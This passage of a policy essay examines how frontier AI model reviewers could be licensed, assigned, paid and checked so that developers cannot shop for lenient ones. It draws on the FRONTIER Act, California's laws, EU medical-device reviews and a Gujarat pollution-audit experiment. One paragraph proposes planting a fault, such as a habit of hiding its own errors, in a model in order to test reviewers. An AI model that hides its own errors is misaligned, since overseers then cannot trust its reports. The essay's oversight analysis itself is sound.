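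There is a reasonable case for some immunity. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed review, says that open-ended liability discourages reviewers from entering the field, and Chowdhury has called for legal protection for them. The bill defines a catastrophe as an event that could seriously hurt or kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. One successful claim on that scale could bankrupt a reviewer like METR, and the threat of a second would not deter it further. But a limit on damages, set at an amount reviewers could insure, would protect small reviewers without protecting those who had deliberately misled the public.

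An unfavorable assessment would not automatically stop a release. The developer would have to respond to the IVO's recommendations, and regulations could require some repairs. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. This limits the harm a mistaken reviewer could do and makes a lenient report somewhat less valuable to the developer.

The bill would give the government 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. If the bill became law at the start of 2027 and everyone kept to the timetable, a developer might not need an IVO until the middle of 2028. Government auditors would then report each year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were of the AI industry.

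### California's two laws

California has already passed two laws on AI reviewers, both signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system for designating IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to get a review.

SB 813 changed greatly before it passed. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. This valuable protection would have given developers good reason to seek certification from whichever body granted it most easily.

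By July 2026 that presumption had gone, and the bill would instead have created a commission to write safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that version, describes a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went substantially further. Buyers could have seen which standard a developer had met, and careful developers would have had a reason to choose the harder one. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed amendments on 24 August that removed both the commission and the requirement for the state to develop standards.

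The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how reviewers can become IVOs. As in the federal bill, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An IVO may charge reasonable market rates but may not accept terms that tie its payment to the results. California's law is stricter on payment than the FRONTIER Act. An IVO must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control.

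California's law, however, lacks two essential parts of a regulatory market. The state doesn't set a safety outcome that models must meet, and the listed reasons for suspending an IVO don't include the failure of models it passed. The agency must consider matters such as conflicts of interest, misleading statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity. It could perhaps treat repeated bad judgements as evidence of incompetence, but an IVO with good records and a lenient method would probably avoid suspension.

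The law makes an audit under an identified standard relevant but not conclusive when someone sues over harm from an AI system. A court could therefore give less weight to a superficial audit, whereas the early version of the law would have started by presuming that a certified developer had been careful. Developers would have a reason to choose a stricter reviewer if they thought a court would look closely at the review.

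AB 1405 deals with who may call themselves an auditor. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the state must open the register by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer the audits the law covers, and anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. Auditors may not take on a client if they have a financial or personal interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The agency can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules.

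An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from working for a company for a year after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the past year. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An auditor could finish a favourable report and apply for a job at the company days later, unless the general rule against conflicts of interest prevented it. Many people who can test frontier models could also work for a developer, so this change may matter more in AI than in most other industries.

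The register would keep a developer from using an unregistered auditor for a covered audit and make it easier to complain about known auditors, but the developer could still choose the most lenient registered auditor. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks controls needed to comply with state law, so many tests of a model's dangerous capabilities may not need a registered auditor.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system with more required audits. OpenAI also called them a step in the right direction, but said it would prefer a federal requirement. BSA thought it was too early for a single state to create its own system for IVOs.

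### Lighter rules in Connecticut and the European Union

Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May 2026. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the state sets safety outcomes, independent experts check whether products meet them, and companies that take part earn a signal they can show to customers. This is closer to Hadfield and Clark's model than California's law is, because the state defines the result. But companies that dislike the outcomes can stay out, and unless some that might fail also join, the pilot won't show whether setting outcomes can work.

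The European Union does not license reviewers of frontier models. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for independent outside evaluations of models that could pose systemic risks. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security. The developer decides who meets these criteria. It can also skip the outside evaluation if it searches early and cannot find anyone suitable, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

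These criteria exclude incompetent reviewers better than lenient ones. A biologist with a secure laboratory and years of experience could meet them all and still interpret every doubtful result in the developer's favour. The exception for a failed search makes sense while there are so few reviewers, but a developer could also qualify for it by offering reviewers poor terms.

### Europe's reviewers of medical devices

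For medical devices, by contrast, the EU has used licensed private reviewers since the 1990s. The manufacturer of a riskier device, such as a hip implant, needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated. All notified bodies apply the same legal requirements. The manufacturer can choose any that covers its type of device, in any member state, and pays for the review. One certificate allows it to sell the device throughout the EU. The original 1993 law prohibited tying reviewers' pay to the results of their inspections.

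This system had most of the features that American lawmakers now propose, and a manufacturer could still find lenient reviewers. In 2012, journalists from the medical journal *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a company that wanted to sell a metal hip implant, similar in design to implants that had already harmed patients. *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (Cohen, 2012) describes how they found notified bodies willing to help it towards approval. The journalists were looking for weak reviewers, so their investigation can't show how common such reviewers were. But a real manufacturer could have searched in the same way, and would have needed only one notified body to agree.

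The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) got past a weak inspection, but it is not known to have shopped for a lenient inspector. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material until French inspectors found out in 2010. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received its implants. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and visited the company repeatedly, but it announced its visits and PIP hid the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products themselves, although they had to act on signs of a problem.

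To catch an AI developer that hid evidence in the same way, a licensed reviewer would need to check the deployed model without warning. This is difficult when the developer controls the building, the computers and the model.

A French appeal court nevertheless held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent towards women who received the implants. The FRONTIER Act's immunity clause would bar the same kind of claim by people hurt in a catastrophe after a careless AI review, because carelessness is not wilful misconduct.

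The EU responded to these scandals by supervising the reviewers more closely. From 2013, officials from several countries jointly inspected notified bodies, which made it harder for one government to tolerate a weak reviewer that brought in business. Notified bodies also had to make surprise visits to manufacturers. A 2017 law required every notified body to reapply under stricter rules, but manufacturers could still choose their reviewer.

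When the new rules took effect in May 2021, only about 20 notified bodies had qualified to review devices under them, compared with more than 50 under the old law. Manufacturers waited a long time for certificates, and in 2023 the EU gave many existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to meet the new requirements.

A shortage of reviewers can make them stricter. A manufacturer that has waited a year for a review is unlikely to switch reviewers over a difficult question, and a reviewer with plenty of other clients can manage without that manufacturer's business. But a shortage also puts pressure on the government to relax the rules so that useful products can be sold. AI has far fewer reviewers than medical devices had, so a strict licensing test could quickly cause a similar shortage. Letting existing reviewers work under provisional licences, with closer supervision, might reduce the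 disruption.

### Whether reviewers should compete for developers

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, is one of the main advocates of IVOs, and Fathom sponsored SB 813. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Fortune* that the public learned about the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have found out. This is a strong argument for requiring outside review, but not for letting developers choose the reviewer.

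Freedman also wants to separate technical judgements from political ones. Elected governments would decide how safe a model has to be, and independent experts would determine whether it met that standard. Scholl objects that facts can still be politically disputed after experts establish them. Vaccines, for example, come under political attack even though they are safe.

Scholl's main objection is that an IVO will do the minimum the government requires and compete for clients on speed and cost. He points out that the American government had also certified the credit rating agencies before 2008, and that this did not keep them strict. He adds that Fathom's version is weaker than Hadfield and Clark's, because the reviewer's only meaningful penalty would cut off its own income.

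Hadfield and Clark would answer that doing the minimum is fine if the minimum is high enough. Restaurants can compete on price without serving unsafe food, provided that inspectors can measure safety and are willing to close restaurants that fail. The disagreement is therefore about whether officials could tell that an AI reviewer had missed something, and whether they would then act.

Scholl has some reason to doubt that they would. He notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, were fined just $745,000. AI would probably have even fewer licensed reviewers. If three IVOs each served two large developers, revoking one licence would leave a third of the industry looking for a new reviewer and give the two remaining IVOs 50% more work each. An official might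 reasonably prefer a warning, and reviewers who expected this would fear the licensing rules less. Smaller penalties, such as a ban on new clients, would be easier to use.

Fathom concedes part of Scholl's argument. It thinks review should be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and says a competitive market suits voluntary review better than mandatory review. Yet the FRONTIER Act would use competing reviewers for catastrophic risks. Fathom also leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many.

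Competition is supposed to encourage better methods, and Scholl thinks random assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient reviewer but remove that benefit. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes relying on insurers instead of IVOs, because insurers would have their own money at risk. Under the current proposals, though, a reviewer has little commercial reason to improve its methods to find more faults, unless its clients want to hear about them. It has much more reason to make reviews faster and cheaper. Some of that would help everyone, since quicker tests leave more time for other tests, but a developer would pay just as readily for a quick test that found fewer faults.

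## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

Under most licensing proposals, a developer would choose its reviewer and pay for the review. A government could take away either power and leave the other. We can compare these two changes using the earlier reviewer, which has a fee of 2 and future business worth 20, spread over five clients. We assume that a developer who pays directly does so only for a pass, while an outside fund pays the same fee whatever the result.

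| Who chooses | Who pays | What leniency earns the reviewer | Lost by refusing a pass | Chance of exposure at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | The fee and the client's future business | 6 | 30% |
| Developer | Fund | The client's future business | 4 | 20% |
| Board | Developer | The fee | 2 | 10% |
| Board | Fund | Nothing | 0 | Any |

In this example, taking away the developer's choice of reviewer helps more than taking away its control of the payment, because future business is worth more to the reviewer than one fee. If a fund pays whichever reviewer the developer picks, reviewers can still win future business by being lenient.

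Even a reviewer with nothing to gain from leniency may be careless. If a careful review costs the reviewer 1 more than a careless one, the reviewer will take care only if being careless carries at least a 5% chance of losing the 20. So somebody also has to check the reviews. An experiment in India changed how pollution auditors were chosen, paid and checked, all at once.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

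In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which measured its pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

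The old system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate renewed every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and an audit firm had to give up a client after three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. All auditors measured against the same legal limits and used the same technology and standard procedures as the people who later checked their work, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

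Despite these rules, nobody trusted the reports. Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. Factories that stayed in the old system said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors paid so little had probably not taken the measurements.

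The experiment covered 473 factories in Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.
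3. Engineering colleges took a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew how likely these back-checks were, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors who came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

### More honest reports and less pollution

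Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of factories in the old system. Auditors in that system had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. They had put 73% between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

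The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, which would leave them at around 5% of readings. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant in the new one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the result. The same firms told the truth more often when the factory could neither choose nor pay them. For AI, this suggests that a licensing body could screen out every dishonest applicant and still get lenient reviews from the rest.

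Factories in the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at factories in the old system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly.

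The dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report, made most of the reductions. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was under 1.5 times the limit. Similarly, honest AI reviews might change little if developers could release a model regardless of the result.

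Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the new system at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, reported that the regulator was changing its rules in response to the study.

### Which part of the new system worked

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked them, they could keep the extra money or give some of it back to the factory. If the colleges checked readings but factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the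 measurements.

Paying auditors for accuracy probably had some effect of its own. When this began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, interrupting a steady decline. But something else could have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that back-checks also helped. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at factories in the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

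The study also ended after two years, which may have been too soon for auditors and the people checking them to start colluding. The risk of collusion would be greater in AI, where a few organisations would keep checking one another's work.

### Checking a reviewer when the right answer is disputed

In Gujarat, a second measurement at the same chimney was a good guide to whether the auditor had told the truth, but AI has no equivalent. In the joint government tests, the American team got a higher score than the British team on the same reading test by putting more work into its prompts. If the American team had been the reviewer and the British team had done the back-check, a bonus for matching scores would have penalized the Americans for getting more out of the model.

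A better rule for AI would penalise a reviewer only for missing something the second team found. The reviewer would get credit for an extra finding if the second team could reproduce it. This would reward thorough elicitation without encouraging reviewers to report every suspicion.

An oversight body could also create cases where it knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), which suggests secretly changing something to see whether the monitor reports it. In AI, the body could train a fault into a model, such as a habit of hiding its own errors, and give that model to a reviewer as an ordinary assignment. This would catch reviewers who barely looked, but it would be a weaker test of whether reviewers can find natural faults, which may be subtler than planted ones. The developer would also have to help without warning the reviewer.

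AI reviews are also much rarer than pollution readings. If six developers each had four reviews a year, back-checking 20% of them would produce about five checks. With five reviewers, each would be checked about once a year, which is far too little to base their pay on. An AI scheme would probably have to back-check most reviews, at least at first.

Back-checks would not catch everything a developer could offer a reviewer. A factory owner has to bribe an assigned auditor to influence them, but an AI developer can legally offer research access, free computing or a well-paid job next year, and may not even have to mention these benefits.

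### Assignment by an oversight board

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audits in fields from finance to nursing homes and draws lessons for AI. It concludes that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay the auditor. It also proposes an oversight board to set the scope and standards of audits and discipline auditors who break the rules. The board could make developers change auditors regularly and ban auditors from selling them other services.

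Raji and colleagues take as their model the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. They cite research in which auditors that the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. But the board only supervises auditors, and American companies still choose their own. Its record is therefore better evidence for supervising auditors than for assigning them.

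The strongest objection to assignment is that it removes the reward for reviewing well. Suppose again that five reviewers have a 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% chance of finding a particular fault. A developer who wants a lenient reviewer will pick the one with a 50% chance, while a lottery raises the average chance to 70%. But the best reviewer then gets a fifth of the work, the same as the worst, and has no commercial reason to develop a better test.

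In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes a partial answer to this problem, which it calls "evaluator shopping". A government agency would rate reviewers, and the highly rated ones could be entered in a lottery for assignments, especially when the stakes are high. If only the top three of the five reviewers qualified, the average chance of finding the fault would rise to 80%, and the other two would have a reason to improve. The agency would need good ratings, for which Anthropic suggests criteria such as the rigour of a reviewer's public reasoning, which officials can judge without repeating the tests. A reviewer could score well on this by reasoning carefully about the results of a weak test, so the ratings should also count faults that back-checks show the reviewer missed.

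Outside high-stakes cases, the framework would let developers hire their own reviewer. The agency could act if that reviewer was unqualified, had a stake in the developer, or had too little time or access. This would rule out the worst choices, but a developer could still pick the most lenient reviewer who qualified.

A lottery can also pick a reviewer with the wrong expertise. It might assign a specialist in monitoring software to judge whether a model could help design a virus. The board could hold a separate lottery for each subject, but some subjects have only one or two suitable reviewers. Reviewers also need to know the company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's affairs. But Raji and colleagues cite a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before.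 A term of two or three years might be a reasonable compromise, though there is no good evidence on the right length for AI.

Developers would also want to reject some reviewers, such as those with poor security. If a developer could reject one of the five without giving a reason, it would remove the strictest, and the average chance of finding the fault would fall from 70% to 65%. In a subject with only two reviewers, a single veto would let the developer choose its reviewer again. The board should therefore decide whether an objection is justified.

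### Pooled funds

Someone still has to pay an assigned reviewer. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay reviewers. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditors. Six companies would raise between $60 million and $300 million a year, which would probably cover several reviewers the size of METR.

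The fund would set minimum qualifications, approve methods of evaluation and rotate reviewers who work with only one company. It would also give reviewers a protected way to report interference. Anthropic's framework also mentions pooled or government funding, but mainly as a way to keep reviewers financially independent, and it does not require the fund to choose them. Duflo and colleagues warn that if a pool does not assign reviewers, companies would remain free to shop for lenient ones.

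The main danger is that the companies could capture the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, but they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. The Forum belongs to the developers, who could influence the choice of administrator, the qualifications for reviewers and the list of approved methods. A company that provided a third of a voluntary fund could also threaten to leave after a harsh review. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, and barring developers from the board would reduce their influence over appointments.

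A common fund would also become the reviewers' most important client, and possibly their only one. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a single client never gained by refusing that client a pass, because the reviewer had no other business to protect. If the fund's managers disliked controversy, every reviewer would have a reason to be lenient, including those that would have been strict with an individual developer. The managers might mind harsh findings less than a developer would, but reviewers would also need some protection from the managers, such as multi-year grants and a right of appeal.

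Donors have interests as well. AVERI is a nonprofit that calls for outside audits of frontier AI. Fortune (2026) reports that its backers include the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI, and Fathom, which campaigns for licensed reviewers. Both could benefit from certain kinds of audit rules, though neither wants a particular developer to pass. AVERI also accepts donations from current and former employees of the leading developers, but not from executives.

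Public funding avoids most of these problems with developers. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for the government's classified cybersecurity tests. The centres' government contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for income. The memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

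Under this plan, the Department of Defense would assign a model to a centre, and the developer would give the centre access. For each threshold, the centre would report that the model exceeded it, that the model did not exceed it, or that the centre could not determine which. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide whether the model needed special handling. At present the NSA helps set the benchmarks, and its director alone decides whether a model meets them, so the plan would at least bring in an outside opinion.

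But the centres would depend on the Department of Defense, which also buys AI. If the department wanted to use a model quickly, a centre might hesitate to report a problem. The reports would be classified, so the public couldn't see whether this had happened. The plan also relies on developers to volunteer, and the memo admits that they may avoid tests they can't examine.

### Insurers who bear the loss

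When a reviewer works for an insurer, the insurer loses money if the review is wrong. In his essay for AI Frontiers, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess a developer's models with its own specialists or hire an outside firm. It would have to pay the claims if it underestimated the risk, and it would lose the developer to a competing insurer if it overestimated it.

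Developers could still choose the most optimistic insurer. Suppose a developer's expected claims are $100 million a year, and four insurers make honest estimates with a standard deviation of $20 million. The lowest estimate will average about $80 million. If claims arrive often enough, an insurer that charged this would lose about $20 million a year until it raised its price or went out of business, whereas a paid reviewer who made the same mistake would keep the fee.

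Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in the 1890s because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he thinks this works because the buyers are mostly the people at risk, as with fire codes. He thinks this is less true of AI. He also thinks insurance would be easier for the government to supervise than licensed reviewers, because officials would only have to set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay.

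However, it would not make AI easier to understand, and insurers have little data on past losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the safety controls those clients describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a system for verifying their clients' security. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) also draws on cyber insurance to argue that making developers liable may not be the best way to promote safety.

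Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and that they could charge more for AI systems that are hard to evaluate, which would give developers a reason to be open. The insurer would also reassess a developer after a major change, such as a new frontier training run. These answers are reasonable if insurers want to cover AI, but many don't yet. According to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, in January 2026 insurers got new standard forms for excluding AI from their policies, and policies that expressly cover it are still the exception.

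Freedman and Hadfield argue that independent verification has to come before insurance, because insurers have no trusted basis for judging catastrophic AI risk. Verification and insurance could instead develop together, since insurers that commission reviews create work for reviewers. But insurers writing the first policies would have to rely on reviewers whose accuracy nobody had yet measured.

An insurer can also protect itself without making anything safer, by writing exclusions into the policy or fighting claims in court. An essay published by the Institute for Law & AI, whose author works for the AI Underwriting Company, discusses whether insurers will spread good safety practices or mainly use legal manoeuvres to shield their clients, and whether outside verification could turn into box-ticking. An insurer cares about the claims it will have to pay, and a cheap checklist may be enough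 to predict those.

Insurance works worst for the largest disasters, because an insurer can't lose more than its capital. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its insurer has $5 billion in capital. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $50 million, so it has a reason to care about just 5% of the harm. Weil accepts that insurers would be no better than paid auditors for such risks. He wants them to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight for extreme risks.

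He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost if one of them causes a catastrophe, as American law does for nuclear power companies. If six developers with $50 billion each were jointly liable, there would be $300 billion to pay for the damage. Each would want its competitors to have strict reviewers, which would make it hard for any one developer to choose a lenient reviewer. But all six might still prefer low standards if they thought a disaster was unlikely or that the government would cover most of the cost.

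### Public reviewers

A government can also carry out the reviews itself, so that developers neither choose nor pay the reviewer. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that, with roughly five leading frontier AI laboratories, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. Anthropic also says in its framework that government evaluators could eventually replace independent ones.

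The American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, but it has far too little money for such a large role. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work the government has assigned it. METR's recent funding commitments are nearly five times CAISI's yearly budget, although donors may pay them over several years. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* says an expanded centre would need special hiring powers and competitive salaries to attract good researchers.

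A shortage of staff can weaken even a compulsory test. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but would not let it block them. A developer could also release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI could test only two models at a time and five developers were ready to launch in the same month, three models might be released untested without anybody breaking the rules. Developers could even time their launches for busy periods. If developers instead had to wait for late evaluations, they would have a reason to support a larger budget for CAISI, but the delays could be expensive for companies whose models were safe.

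Public reviewers can also miss problems or become too trusting. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST's regular tests of facial recognition went years without measuring differences between racial groups. NIST began measuring them only after outside researchers had exposed the problem, and it then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Raji and colleagues also say that the US Food and Drug Administration has largely relied on companies' own benchmarks when assessing medical devices that use AI. A developer can't choose a milder reviewer when there is only one public reviewer, but the review may still be lenient if it relies on the developer's own evidence.

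Political pressure could make a public reviewer too lenient or too harsh. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals may prefer not to hear about a serious fault, while one in dispute with a developer may want its reviewer to find one. The case for a public reviewer is therefore strongest if its director has a fixed term and can publish conclusions without a minister's approval. Private reviewers would still be useful as a check on the public one.

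Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience testing frontier models than most public bodies, but it depends on developers' cooperation. No British law lets it demand access to a model, and it could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. A developer that disliked its findings could offer less access next time, though doing so openly would attract attention.

The European Union has given its AI Office stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and the developer has no say in who examines the model. The European Commission, of which the office is part, can demand access to the model and fine a developer that refuses. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the office to a model that may pose a systemic risk. But the office can evaluate a model only to investigate such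 a risk, or when a company's documents aren't enough to establish whether it has complied with the law, so its role is closer to that of an investigator than a routine reviewer before release.

### Choosing between countries

A developer that can't choose its reviewer within a country may still be able to choose the country. It could launch first where the test is easiest, or skip countries with strict tests. Suppose a strict review would cost $100 million in delays and repairs. The developer would accept this to enter a market worth $1 billion in profit, but not one worth $50 million. Small countries therefore have little power to be strict alone, and even if the developer stayed out of their market, someone abroad could still use the model to carry out a cyberattack on them.

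Countries could make testing cheaper by recognising each other's reviews, but this would again let developers shop for a lenient reviewer. One weak reviewer could give a model access to every market, as with medical devices in the European Union. If four countries recognised one another's AI reviews and a developer could try each in turn, an unsafe model with a 20% chance of wrongly passing any one review would have a 59% chance of being allowed into all four markets.

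If a model instead had to pass all four reviews, the unsafe model's chance of passing would fall to 0.16%. But a safe model with an 80% chance of passing each review would have only a 41% chance of passing all four. Requiring two reviews would let through 4% of unsafe models and 64% of safe ones, before any repairs or appeals. These figures again assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes.

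The same trade-off exists between American states and the federal government. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws on catastrophic AI risks only if the federal rules are at least as strong as the best measures in its framework. Otherwise, a weak federal review could replace a strict state one, giving developers a more lenient reviewer even if they hadn't sought one.

Countries could also recognise one shared review and draw lots to decide which government led it, with a second government checking the work. The developer could not pick the most lenient country, and a safe model would not have to pass the same test several times. Every member would have to trust the others with unreleased models, which the United States and Europe might manage more easily than the United States and China. A developer could still avoid the review by releasing an open-weight model from a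 country outside the arrangement, since people everywhere could download it.

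## Sharing information about past and rejected reviews

Developers that can choose a reviewer, or a country, gain most from the choice when nobody sees the reviews they don't publish. If readers learn that a developer commissioned four reviews and published one, they can give the published review less weight. A developer that expects this has less reason to commission extra reviews.

### What the number of reviews tells a reader

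Readers can judge a published pass better if they know how many reviews the developer commissioned, and much better if they also know the outcomes. In the earlier example, where half of all models were unsafe, a model with a published pass had a 20% chance of being unsafe if that was its only review. The chance was 37% if the developer had commissioned four reviews and would publish any pass it got, and 94% if readers also knew that the other three reviewers had failed the model.

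Better information would also help developers that don't shop. Suppose half of all developers commission one review, the other half commission four, and every developer publishes one pass if it gets any. Readers who can't tell the two groups apart should put the chance that a passed model is unsafe at 31%. If they can see the number of reviews, the figure falls to 20% for developers that commissioned one and rises to 37% for those that commissioned four.

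Information about past and rejected reviews can be shared in four ways. A register can list every review that begins, a developer can explain why it replaced a reviewer, one reviewer can pass its findings to the next, and a reviewer can send its report to a regulator and the developer at the same time.

### A register of every review begun

American regulators once considered a similar duty for clinical trials. An institutional review board (IRB) is an ethics committee that must approve research on people before it starts. In 1998 government inspectors said they had heard of "a few situations" in which researchers or their sponsors disliked one board's review and went to another without telling it about the first. The inspectors wanted researchers and sponsors to tell each board about any earlier review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the public whether to adopt this rule in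 a notice titled *Institutional Review Boards* (2002).

The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) explains that the agency dropped the idea after receiving 55 comments. Most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and did not think it was a significant problem. Many expected a rule to cause extra work and delays, especially for trials at several sites. The federal office that protects research subjects also had no reason to believe that shopping happened regularly. The FDA concluded that shopping either did not happen or was not serious enough to justify a rule.

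Supporters had argued that secrecy between boards damaged public trust and left the boards "operating in a vacuum", according to *Under scrutiny*, an article on the comments. Opponents pointed to the lack of data, but the FDA would probably have received few reports of shopping even if it had been common. If a sponsor hides a rejection from the second board, that board has nothing to report, and the first board knows only that the sponsor stopped seeking its approval. Since the rule never took effect, there is also no evidence of what it would have done.

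The FDA's worry about workload matters less for frontier AI. If six developers each commissioned four reviews a year, the register would gain 24 entries a year, which a journalist could read in an afternoon.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require part of such a register. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer would have to list each assessment of catastrophic risk it had conducted under its safety policy, the results of each, and the extent to which it had used a third party. The bill would prohibit the developer from knowingly giving a false impression of any of these. This might reveal an unpublished failure. But a developer could say that a review it broke off had produced no result, or that an informal one fell outside the policy.

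California's register will list auditors but won't include their audits. Customers will be able to use it to check that an auditor is registered, but not to find out which developers have dropped that auditor.

### Reasons for replacing a reviewer

An American listed company that changes its auditor has four business days to report the change to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*, the company must say whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor left, whether its board approved the decision, and whether either of the auditor's last two annual reports was adverse or qualified. It must also describe any serious disagreement during that period, even one it later settled to the auditor's satisfaction. The old auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account. If the auditor refuses to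 write one, the company must disclose the refusal.

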